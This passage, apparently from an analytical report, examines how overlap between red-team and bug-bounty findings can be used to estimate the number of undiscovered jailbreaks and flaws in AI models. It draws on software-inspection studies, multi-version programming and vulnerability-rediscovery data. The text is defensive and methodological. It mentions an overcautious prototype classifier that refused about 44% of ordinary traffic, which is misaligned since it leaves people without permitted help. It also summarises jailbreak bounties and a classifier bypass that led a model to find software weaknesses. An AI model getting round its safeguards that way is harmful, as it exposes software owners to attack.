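Developers do divide testing this way. OpenAI's public safety bounty, launched in March, covers harmful actions by AI agents, among other things, but excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI may also move reports between this bounty and its separate security bounty, depending on which one covers the problem. A flaw may therefore end up on only one list even if a tester reports it to the wrong programme. Anthropic likewise excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty for security bugs and asks people to email them to a separate address. Two programmes divided like this would have almost no duplicates, even if their testers had read the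 same material.

Separate assignments can also cancel out the effect of public lore. Suppose each of two areas contains 25 flaws that public lore exposes and 75 others. In its own area, each team finds 80% of the exposed flaws and 10% of the others, as in the earlier example. In the other area, it finds only 12% and 1.5%. Each team then reports about 32 flaws, the expected overlap is about 5, and the estimate is 199, close to the true total of 200.

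The pooled estimate is almost exactly right, and two independent searches with lists of this length would also be expected to share about 5 findings. But it is right only because two errors happened to be the same size and cancelled out. The two teams relied on lore just as heavily as the teams whose estimate was 90. Estimating each area separately gives 27.5 × 4.1 ÷ 2.5, or about 45 flaws per area, which again makes 90 in all.

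### Rewards for new findings

Bug bounties usually pay only once for each flaw. Under the security bug rules Anthropic published in May 2026, only the first reproducible report of a bug earns a reward, and bugs with the same underlying cause share one reward. Anthropic also warns that it will probably close reports about one group of bugs in Claude Code, its programming tool, as duplicates because a fix already under way should cover them. A bug recorded as a duplicate may therefore be one that the company already knew about but no other outsider had reported.

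In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks", and according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, its more recent programme pays up to $35,000 for novel techniques. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first person to find one that got the model to answer five questions about biological risks, and the company could give smaller awards for partial successes. In July OpenAI turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. The announcement mentions neither novelty nor duplicates, so it is unclear whether a second report of the same jailbreak would earn anything.

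Rules like these can remove duplicates before anyone compares the lists. In the earlier example, two independent teams each find 40 of 200 flaws and share 8. Suppose the second team learns that the developer already knows about six of the shared flaws. It leaves them out of its report because they would earn nothing. Its list shrinks to 34 and the overlap to 2, so the estimate rises from 200 to 40 × 34 ÷ 2 = 680. Together the teams have still found 72 different flaws and missed 128, but the estimate implies that they missed 608.

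Testers bound by non-disclosure agreements often can't know what others have reported, so they may submit everything and leave the developer to close the repeats. A reader who sees only the rewarded findings gets the same misleading counts. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises OpenAI for publishing nothing about which reports it accepts or rejects, or why. The criticism concerns fair payment, but estimating overlap also requires data on the rejected duplicates.

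Some testers may leave out anything that depends on a public technique, whether or not another team has reported it. Such a novelty rule can make the estimate too high if it applies to one team, or too low if it applies to both. In the example with 50 flaws in public lore and 150 others, each team found 55 flaws, of which 15 were outside public lore. If only the second team withholds the publicly known ones, it reports 15 findings, the expected overlap is 1.5, and the estimate is 55 × 15 ÷ 1.5 = 550. If both teams withhold them, the estimate is 15 × 15 ÷ 1.5 = 150, which is correct for flaws outside public lore but omits the 50 that attackers are most likely to know about.

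A novelty rule can also change what testers search for. A tester who expects others to have reported the easy flaws has a reason to look for harder ones. This reduces overlap, as withholding findings does, but it also increases the total number of flaws the teams find, whereas withholding only makes the report less complete.

### Fixes between rounds

Suppose the first team finds 40 of 200 equally findable flaws, and the developer fixes 30 of them before the second team starts. The second team finds 20% of the remaining 170 flaws, or 34, including 2 of the 10 that the developer left unfixed. The estimate is again 40 × 34 ÷ 2 = 680, and again 128 flaws remain that neither team found.

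The three counts are the same as when the second team withheld six findings, so someone who has only the counts can't tell which correction to make. Here the analyst should remove the 30 fixed flaws from the first list, which gives 10 × 34 ÷ 2 = 170, the number of flaws in the model that the second team tested. In the earlier case, the analyst should put the six withheld findings back on the second list.

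It can be hard to tell which flaws a fix has removed. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Amazon researchers then found a way around them that led the model to identify weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, and made the model available again on 1 July after a suspension of more than two weeks. A team that tested in early June and one that tested in July would both name Claude Fable 5 in their reports, but the second team would have been very unlikely to find the same flaw.

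The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one, so it may well have stopped some jailbreaks that nobody had reported. The developer could check for such changes by running the first team's successful prompts on the system the second team tested. Any that no longer worked would have to come off the first team's list.

### Training against public techniques

Developers also fix flaws that no red team has reported to them. In a report on its safeguards, Anthropic says it pays outside companies to monitor public forums for jailbreaks and has prepared several kinds of rapid response. It has also drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it proposes to use to decide how quickly to respond. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for how easily an attacker could obtain it, while one that takes months of specialist work to discover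 may get zero. So of two otherwise similar jailbreaks, Anthropic should deal with the public one first.

Developers can also train safeguards against known techniques before any test begins. To train the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers rewrote example requests in the style of different jailbreaks. They also gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and had it write new attacks.

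Two teams that rely on public jailbreak techniques will both do badly against such a system. If neither finds any flaws, the plain formula becomes 0 × 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Chapman's version gives 1 × 1 ÷ 1 − 1 = 0, an estimate of zero flaws regardless of how many the model has.

When two teams both find nothing, the second team's result is more reassuring if it searched independently of the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak, and that a team would find it 60% of the time if it existed. After one team finds nothing, the chance that the jailbreak exists falls to 29%. If a second team with the same ability searches independently and also finds nothing, it falls to 14%. But if the second team tries exactly what the first team tried and gets the same results, the chance stays at 29%.

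Training a model against the teams' techniques makes their failure to find flaws even less informative. If training has reduced each team's chance of finding an existing universal jailbreak from 60% to 10%, the first team's failure lowers the chance that one exists only from 50% to 47%. A second team using the same techniques would not change that estimate.

An outside firm's tests of Fable 5 come close to this situation. Anthropic reports that the firm sent harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model complied with none. This is good evidence that those 30 techniques don't work in single messages. If another firm had tried the same 30, it would almost certainly have reported the same result, and readers would have learned very little.

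However, when teams bring their own ideas, training the model against public jailbreak techniques can remove a source of error. If the developer fixes all 50 publicly known flaws in the example, and each team independently finds 10% of the other 150, each team is expected to find 15 flaws, with 1.5 found by both. The estimate is then 15 × 15 / 1.5 = 150, which is correct. With so few duplicates, real estimates would vary widely around 150.

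### Anthropic's two classifier tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty that tested a prototype of these classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Around 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates their total effort at about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". They submitted 113 reports, and none contained a universal jailbreak. One seemed to at first, but Anthropic traced it to an error in how it had set up the system and did not count it against the classifiers.

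In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version that focused on chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams (three individuals and a pair) did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The four teams received $55,000 in total, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

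| | Bounty on the prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 participants |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | About 4,720 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | For most of the test, one resubmission after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader that testers could rerun |
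| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of questions answered | $10,000 for the first to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The invited testers and the public attacked different systems, so the flaws the public found may not be ones the invited testers had missed. The prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. By the time of the demonstration, Anthropic had developed a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. The company also says, in the blog post *Constitutional Classifiers*, that the demonstration's automatic grader gave testers faster feedback than a real attacker would have. The questions and prizes differed too. Any of these changes could explain the different result, so the tests don't show how much the new group of testers contributed to it.

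They do show how much a single test's result can depend on when it stops. If the demonstration had ended after five days, it too would have produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so the later successes weren't due to a change in the safeguards.

The first test also shows signs of shared failure. Participants said they had tried public templates, among many other techniques, but the successful reports included none of the established universal jailbreaks that work on unprotected models. Hours that different people spent on techniques the classifiers had learned to block were not independent attempts to find a flaw. *Constitutional Classifiers* doesn't report how many of the 4,720 hours went to such techniques, so the total may overstate how thorough the search was.

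A follow-up bounty in May 2025 began with people from the first one, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. If they had found nothing again, that would have been weaker evidence than the same result from new testers.

### Testing in 2026

Anthropic has changed both its models and its safeguards since these tests. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a new version of the safeguards that had gone through more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

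Fable 5 went through more tests before its release in June, but most were narrower. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a particular task. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. The security firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get an older model with Fable's safeguards to create ransomware, and failed.

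Treating the two bounties as two lists gives two findings on one, none on the other and no duplicates. Chapman's version of the formula then estimates a total of 3 × 1 ÷ 1 − 1 = 2 flaws, which implies that none remained to be found. But three days after the release, the US government already knew of the Amazon researchers' method. Anthropic considers that jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same software weaknesses. It might not have qualified for a reward in either bounty, but it was serious enough for the company to train a new classifier.

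At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But it said in its launch announcement that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, while the other outside teams had found none. Anthropic doesn't say what the institute did differently. The institute may have had better ideas, more skilled testers or more helpful access. Only better ideas would suggest that the other teams were limited by relying on the same techniques.

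Ongoing programmes will make such comparisons harder. OpenAI's private bounty covers GPT-5.6 and later models, and Anthropic has opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. When reports arrive throughout the year and the developer fixes flaws as it learns of them, there is no clear first and second round. Each finding then needs a date and a record of the safeguards in use that day.

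## How far estimates missed where the truth was known

Nobody knows how many flaws a language model has, so nobody can check a two-list estimate against the true total. Software engineers, however, have asked people to inspect documents whose defects were already known, and have compared separately written programs on the same million inputs. Security researchers don't know how many vulnerabilities a browser or phone has, but they have counted how often different people report the same one.

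### Inspectors and known defects

In a software inspection, several people read a document or program closely and each lists the defects they find. Engineers began applying overlap estimates to these lists to help managers decide whether a document needed another reading. At first they had no good way to check the estimates. In an early application, researchers didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors said they did. This was a weak test, because inspectors have little basis for judging how many defects they all missed.

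Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, compared estimated defect counts with known totals. Software professionals at NASA had inspected requirements documents, which set out what a program must do. One described a cash machine in 17 pages and had 29 defects, and another described a parking garage in 16 pages and had 27. Two more covered software for controlling satellites from the ground. The inspectors read two versions of each, eight documents in all. The defects in the cash machine and parking garage documents were mistakes made in writing them, not planted ones. Later development work had exposed the defects in the satellite documents.

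Each inspector had worked alone, so Briand and colleagues could combine the lists in every possible way. Six inspectors, for example, give 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. The researchers applied six estimators to these groups and compared each estimate with the true total.

Estimates were usually too low, especially for small groups of inspectors. No method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best method had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, the better methods had median errors between 5% and 16%.

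These percentages understate the error in estimates of how many defects remain. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review that found that inspections catch 57% of defects on average. Suppose a document has 100 defects and the inspectors find 57. An estimate that is 27% too low gives a total of 73, so 16 defects seem to remain when the true number is 43. Even an estimate that is 16% too low would put the remainder at 27.

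The plain two-list formula gave an estimate for only 112 of the 139 possible pairs of inspectors, presumably because the other 27 pairs had no defects in common. Leaving out the pairs with the least overlap makes the remaining estimates look lower, but this can't explain the whole shortfall. The same estimator gave an answer for every group of four, and those estimates were still clearly too low.

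Differences in how easy defects are to find seem to be the main cause. With four inspectors, methods that allowed for these differences did better than a method that treated all defects and inspectors alike. Also allowing for differences in the inspectors' general ability added nothing. The preferred method was the jackknife. In its simplest form, it takes the number of defects found and adds a fraction of the number that only one inspector found. With three inspectors the fraction is two-thirds, so if they find 18 defects, 9 of which were found by only one inspector, the estimate is 18 + 6 = 24.

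The inspectors used no prescribed reading technique and held no meetings, so they had fewer obvious reasons than two red teams with a common toolkit to find the same defects, but the estimates were still too low.

*The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used a larger dataset, from 73 inspectors, and favoured different estimators. These are based on sample coverage, the share of the total chance of detection that belongs to the defects already found. More inspectors can improve an estimate, but the best formula for one set of inspections may not be the best for another. An analyst couldn't tell which formula was best for a language model, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

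### Whether a low estimate leads to the wrong decision

A manager needs to know only whether to order another inspection, so an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El Emam and Laitenberger describe a document with 30 defects, of which the inspectors find 20, or 67%. The organisation requires them to find at least 57%. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24, so the inspectors seem to have found 83%. The manager correctly accepts the document, because the true share is also above 57%.

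To see how often this works, they simulated pairs of inspectors reading documents with 30 defects. They varied the difficulty of the defects and the skill of the inspectors across 48 situations and ran each 1,000 times. Chapman's version of the two-list formula gave the best decisions overall and did better than the common practice of never ordering a second inspection. El Emam and Laitenberger worked on both this study and the one using NASA data, but this one was more favourable to using two inspectors, mainly because it applied a different standard.

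Chapman's version can still badly underestimate the total when both inspectors find the same defects easy. In one of the 48 situations, each inspector has a 72% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. On average, each finds 8.8 defects, they share 5.3, and together they find 12.3. The plain formula gives a total of 14.6 and Chapman's gives about 14, but there are 30. The inspectors therefore seem to have found well over 80% of the defects when they have found 41%, and a manager who required 57% would wrongly accept the document.

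A developer who sets a similar threshold for red teams faces the same risk. The estimate can lead to the right decision when the teams have found far more or far fewer flaws than the threshold requires. But positive dependence always makes the search look more complete than it was, so most wrong decisions will be to stop too early.

### Evidence about inspectors' independence

Software engineers have since measured dependence in published inspection datasets for which the true number of defects is known. They used the coefficient of covariation, which for two lists is C ÷ (p̄₁p̄₂), the term that the covariance formula adds to 1. The coefficient differed from zero in most datasets. A fitted curve relating the estimates' errors to the coefficient explained more than 80% of the variation in the errors.

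The first result is weaker than it sounds, because the coefficient is rarely exactly zero even when inspectors search independently. Suppose a document has 30 defects and two inspectors each find 10. The expected overlap is 3⅓ defects, but the actual overlap must be a whole number. Three shared defects give a coefficient of −0.1, and four give 0.2. The size and sign of the coefficient matter more than whether it is zero.

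For two lists, the link between the coefficient and the error follows from the covariance formula. A coefficient of 0.37, for example, makes the plain estimate 27% too low. A close fit between the coefficient and the error is more informative for larger groups of lists and other estimators.

For cases where the true total is unknown, the engineers also proposed judging an estimate by calculating the coefficient with the estimated total instead. With two lists and the plain formula, this check is circular, like the odds ratios in the hepatitis study, and even two copies of the same list would appear independent.

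An earlier analysis found no evidence that inspectors' results were dependent. It arranged a large amount of data from one previous experiment as a simulated series of captures and tested for correlation within the series. But this is good evidence of independence only if the test would probably have detected enough dependence to distort the estimates. The test may also miss dependence that arises because the same defects are easy for all the inspectors to find.

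The NASA inspections are stronger evidence on the practical question, because Briand and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the truth. But the 139 pairs came from only 51 individual lists, so many pairs shared an inspector, and a few unusual inspectors could have affected many of the results.

The tendency to underestimate probably applies to red teams too, since some flaws in a model are also easier to find than others. The sizes of the errors don't apply, because every inspector could read the whole 17-page document, including the passages with hard-to-find defects, while no red team can try every possible prompt. Some flaws may be out of reach for every team, which would tend to make red-team estimates worse.

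The inspection studies also had an agreed list of defects, so researchers could check whether two inspectors had found the same one. Red teams have no such list, and an analyst who counts one flaw as two could hide the effect of positive dependence.

Planting flaws in a model would provide a known total, but software engineers have had trouble with this too. The method assumes that testers find the same share of real defects as of planted ones. If testers find 16 of 20 planted defects and 40 real ones, the estimate is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 real defects. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If testers had found only 40% of the real defects, there would be 100, not 50. Walia and Carver (2008) likewise argue in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that researchers must test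 these methods on naturally occurring defects before anyone relies on them in real projects.

### Programs that failed on the same inputs

The inspection studies measured errors in estimates. The best-known experiment on independence itself concerns multi-version programming, the practice of running several separately written versions of a program. A program that fails on an input is like a red team that misses a flaw.

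For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write programs from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

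The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that this would have happened in about 126 cases. Three or more programs failed together 704 times, which probably would not have happened even once with independent failures. In two cases, eight programs failed on the same input.

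The size of the effect varied greatly between pairs. One program from Irvine failed on all 323 inputs that made one program from Virginia fail. Given their failure rates, they would be expected to share about 0.3 failures by chance. Another pair, with 1,149 and 9,656 failures, shared 15, close to the 11 expected by chance. An average across many pairs would have been badly wrong for both pairs, so a typical value of θ from other red teams might also be far from the right one for a particular pair of teams.

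Knight and Leveson traced some of the failures to misunderstandings that several students shared. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

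Contact between the students probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because they occurred in programs from both universities. Shared reading is harder to rule out. Knight and Leveson let the students consult any reference books they liked, reasoning that separate companies might use the same books too. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the dependence came from common sources and how much from the difficulty of the task.

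Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of multi-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students strongly criticized the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics considered the task too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process too casual. They believed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

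Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. The strongest part of the reply is a later NASA experiment, in which four universities wrote 20 programs using a process close to the one the critics favoured. The researchers, including John Kelly, one of the critics, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

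That makes it hard to blame the result on one careless procedure. The criticism about scale is fairer, although it also applies to the critics' experiments. The programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied.

In the critics' figures, 2 of the 11 faults found after acceptance were an identical pair. That is 18%, compared with 2% of the faults removed earlier. The numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that testing may be better at removing one person's slips than misunderstandings that many people share. If the same is true of language models, other teams are also likely to miss the flaws that survive a first round of red teaming.

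The tenfold excess of shared failures was possible because each program failed so rarely, and it has no direct counterpart for red teams. If two red teams each find a quarter of a model's flaws, they can share at most four times as many findings as chance predicts, and only if their lists are identical. But an overlap of about twice the chance level is enough to make an estimate miss most of the unseen flaws, as in the earlier example of public lore.

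The experiment also had a trusted program to decide what counted as a failure, and no such standard exists for most of what a chatbot might be asked. It does show that people who are told not to communicate, and who work separately, can still be far from independent. The two-list estimate is therefore not justified just because two red teams say they never spoke to each other.

The question is relevant to software again. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program.

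### How often people rediscover a vulnerability

Security researchers have studied overlap for a different purpose. A government that knows of a security vulnerability can keep it secret for spying or tell the developer, who can fix it. Secrecy is riskier if someone else is likely to find the same vulnerability. Two reports from 2017 tried to measure how likely that is, and their main figures differ by more than a factor of two.

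*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected 2,679 records of mostly serious vulnerabilities from four software projects. It counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two parties had reported it.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
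| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The overall rate of 12.7% mostly reflects Chrome, which supplied two-thirds of the records. The low rate for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, is partly due to poor records. Two groups found its most famous vulnerability, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them.

The rate also depends on what counts as a duplicate. The first version of the report, published three months earlier, put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year, according to its abstract on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center. Herr and colleagues then found that some of the Chrome duplicates were the same problem reported twice by Google's automatic testing system or repeatedly by one person. They removed these and revised the Firefox data, which lowered both browsers' rates by about 3 percentage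 points. They also dropped a calculation that applied their rates to the US National Security Agency's secret stock of vulnerabilities.

They kept cases in which two parties had used the same tool. This suits their purpose, because a flaw is just as dangerous if a criminal finds it with a popular tool. But their rate therefore doesn't measure how often independent searches find the same flaw. They acknowledge that they can't tell how independent the discoveries were, since researchers often look where someone else has recently had success.

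Some Chrome and Android vulnerabilities seem to have been much more likely to be reported than others. If all Chrome vulnerabilities had been equally likely to be reported and reports had arrived at random, a rediscovery rate of 10.8% would mean that about 7% of the rediscovered ones had two or more duplicates. The actual share was about 20%. For Android, the same assumptions give about 15%, and the actual share was about 30%. Some vulnerabilities may have been easier to find, or may have stayed open longer and so had more time to be reported.

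In the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs or techniques that take advantage of a vulnerability) from 2002 to 2016. They found that after a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile. CyberScoop gives their figures for other periods, which can be compared with those of Herr and colleagues.

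| Period | Chrome | Android | RAND's private collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 days | 9.5% | 20.2% | 0.87% |
| One year | 10.2% | 21.9% | 5.7% |
| 14 years | No figure | No figure | 40% |

The Chrome and Android rates hardly rise after three months because people have little reason to report a flaw once the developer has published a fix, even if they still find it. The owners of the vulnerabilities in the RAND collection had kept them secret, so rediscoveries could accumulate for years. A rate therefore can't be interpreted without its time period, and even rates for the same period can differ because one count stopped early.

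The vulnerabilities differed as well. Herr and colleagues studied ones that had been reported to open-source developers. Skilled specialists had chosen the vulnerabilities in RAND's collection for use in attacks, and about 60% of them affected closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's. A stockpile also loses the vulnerabilities that outsiders find, so those that remain tend to be harder to find. This may help explain why Ablon and Bogart reported a low yearly rate of rediscovery for a stockpile but also estimated that a quarter of exploits don't survive 18 months after their initial discovery.

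Chrome also differs in that many people look for its bugs, often for a reward. More searchers produce more duplicates even if nothing else changes, as the flood of reports to the Linux kernel's developers showed.

A more basic problem with the RAND figure is that it doesn't measure what governments want to know, which is how often a rival finds a hole that they are keeping secret. Ablon and Bogart had no rival's collection to compare, so they counted the vulnerabilities that had become public. Their count leaves out any hole that a spy agency or criminal group found and kept quiet about. The true rate of rediscovery could be much higher than 5.7%, but the data can't show by how much.

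Outsiders can't check the collection either, because RAND published only summaries of it. Herr and colleagues note that some of the vulnerabilities may have been in use or for sale. Anyone who sells secret vulnerabilities benefits when people believe that others seldom find them, which is a reason for caution, though not evidence that anyone altered the data. Herr and colleagues' own figures are easier to check, but they also leave out everyone who found a vulnerability and didn't report it.

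Neither percentage can be used as a normal level of overlap for red teams. Suppose two teams test one model, and 12.7% of the first team's findings are also in the second team's report. The second team may have found 12.7% of all the model's flaws, independently of the first, in which case the two-list estimate of the total would be right. Or it may have found only 4% of all flaws but been about three times as likely to find one that was on the first team's list, in which case the estimate would be less than a third of the true total.

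The overlap percentage, like the Jaccard index, also rises when each team finds more flaws, so an overlap far above 12.7% would not prove dependence either.

Counting errors like those in the Chrome and OpenSSL records would also be harder to correct in red-team reports, because there is no faulty line of code to show that two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw.

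## Correcting the estimate and reporting a range

After two teams have reported, it is too late to make their searches independent. But an analyst may still be able to correct the estimate, or at least work out how wrong it could be, using information that the counts leave out, such as where each finding came from. The reports, or the people who wrote them, may supply this. The model with 200 flaws is a useful test because its true total is known. Its two teams each reported 55 findings and shared 33.5 on average, which gave a two-list estimate of 90.

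### Estimating by provenance

In that example, the searches were dependent only because public jailbreak techniques made the same 50 flaws easier for both teams to find. The teams searched independently within those 50 flaws and within the other 150. If every finding is labeled with its group, the analyst can apply the formula to each group separately and add the results.

| | Flaws that public lore exposes | Other flaws | Both groups |
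|---|---|---|---|
| First team's findings | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Second team's findings | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Duplicates | 32 | 1.5 | 33.5 |
| Two-list estimate | 40 × 40 ÷ 32 = 50 | 15 × 15 ÷ 1.5 = 150 | 200 |

The total is now correct. Statisticians call this stratification, and *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models* (2025) describes it as a standard way to handle cases that differ in their chances of being on a list. The lists then need to be independent only among cases of the same kind. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) treats this as an important relaxation of the usual assumption.

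The label has to describe the flaw, not how a particular tester found it. A flaw that public lore exposes belongs in the lore group even if both teams' testers found it without that lore. Suppose a tester on one team found a flaw through a forum post and a tester on the other team found it by trial and error. If the analyst puts the flaw in the lore group on the first team's list and in the other group on the second team's list, neither group's calculation will count it as a duplicate. When a report doesn't make clear which group a flaw belongs in, the analyst can try the public techniques and see whether they expose it.

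The drawback of the correction is that the estimate for the other 150 flaws depends on very few duplicates. The expected number is 1.5, but any real pair of reports has a whole number of duplicates. The table shows the results of Chapman's formula if each team finds exactly 15 of the 150.

| Duplicates outside public lore | Chance of this number | Chapman's estimate for the group | Estimated total, with 50 for public lore |
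|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 255 | 305 |
| 1 | 35% | 127 | 177 |
| 2 | 28% | 84 | 134 |
| 3 | 13% | 63 | 113 |

The chance of four or more duplicates is about 5%. All these totals are above the original estimate of 90, but one duplicate more or less can change the estimate by dozens of flaws. With lists this short, Chapman's formula also underestimates the total on average, giving about 127 for the group instead of 150.

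The interval that Carmona and colleagues used for their hepatitis estimate makes the problem plain. It is

N ± 1.96 × √[(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

With one duplicate this gives 127 ± 127, a range of 0 to 254 flaws in the group. The lower end is impossible because the teams have already found 29 of them. Stratification has removed a large hidden error, but the estimate is still very uncertain, as the wide range shows.

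### Wrong and missing labels

Estimating by provenance is very sensitive to one kind of mistake. If public lore exposes a flaw but neither report mentions a public source, the analyst may put the flaw in the other group.

| Lore flaws wrongly placed in the other group | Estimate for the lore group | Estimate for the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 5 | 45 | 77 | 122 |
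| 10 | 40 | 67 | 107 |
| 25 | 25 | 70 | 95 |

Putting five of 200 flaws in the wrong group undoes most of the correction. Both teams are likely to find those five, so they add about three duplicates to a group that should have one or two.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the analyst puts 15 of the 150 other flaws in the lore group, the total falls only from 200 to 189. Counting findings of uncertain origin as lore is therefore safer for the main estimate. Repeating the calculation with those findings in the other group will show how much they affect the total.

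Labels can't correct for a common source that nobody recorded. Suppose members of both teams belong to a private chat group whose techniques expose 10 of the 150 other flaws. Each team finds 8 of those 10 and 7 of the remaining 140, so it still reports 15 findings outside public lore. But the expected number of duplicates among them rises from 1.5 to 6.75, which lowers the estimate for these other flaws to 33 and the estimated total to 83. An analyst might notice that nearly half of each team's supposedly original findings were duplicates, but two independent searches of a set of only 33 flaws would produce the same overlap on average.

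Sometimes only one team has recorded where its findings came from. Gerritse, van der Heijden and Bakker (2015), in *Sensitivity of Population Size Estimation for Violating Parametric Assumptions in Log-linear Models*, discuss the same problem in official registers, where a characteristic such as marital status may appear in only one of two registers. Statisticians can fill in the missing values if these are "missing at random", which means that, among otherwise similar records, whether a value was recorded doesn't depend on the value itself. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) develops a newer method for incomplete records and applies it to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

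The assumption is doubtful for red teams. Testers have good reason to record that they invented an attack, but may leave the field blank if they only half remember taking it from a forum post. If so, filling in the blanks from the completed labels would put too many borrowed findings in the original group, which is the harmful mistake.

### Why deleting the duplicates goes too far

Deleting every duplicate that came from public lore, on the grounds that it reflects shared reading, can make the estimate too high. In the example, this removes 32 findings from each list, leaving each team with 8 lore findings and 15 others. The lists still share 1.5 findings, so the estimate is 23 × 23 ÷ 1.5 = 353. Adding back the 32 deleted flaws gives 385, almost twice the true total.

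The 8 lore findings left on each list are the ones the other team missed, so they cannot overlap. Keeping them raises the estimate, because the formula estimates more unseen flaws when the lists overlap less. Keeping all the findings on the lists but not counting the 32 as duplicates is even worse, because the estimate becomes 55 × 55 ÷ 1.5, or about 2,017.

The analyst should instead remove all 40 lore findings from each list or none of them. Removing them all gives an estimate of 15 × 15 ÷ 1.5 = 150, which is right for the other flaws, but the lore group then needs its own estimate. Deleting individual duplicates is correct only when one team copied them from the other.

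### A table of odds ratios

Many reports contain no usable labels. For these, the analyst can instead multiply the estimated number of unseen flaws by the odds ratio θ to get the true number. In the example, the estimated number is 21.5 × 21.5 ÷ 33.5, or 13.8.

| θ | Unseen flaws (13.8 × θ) | Total | Share of all flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 90 | 85% |
| 2 | 28 | 104 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 132 | 58% |
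| 9 | 124 | 201 | 38% |

All four rows fit the two reports equally well, so the table gives a range instead of a single figure. The width of that range depends on how large θ could reasonably be.

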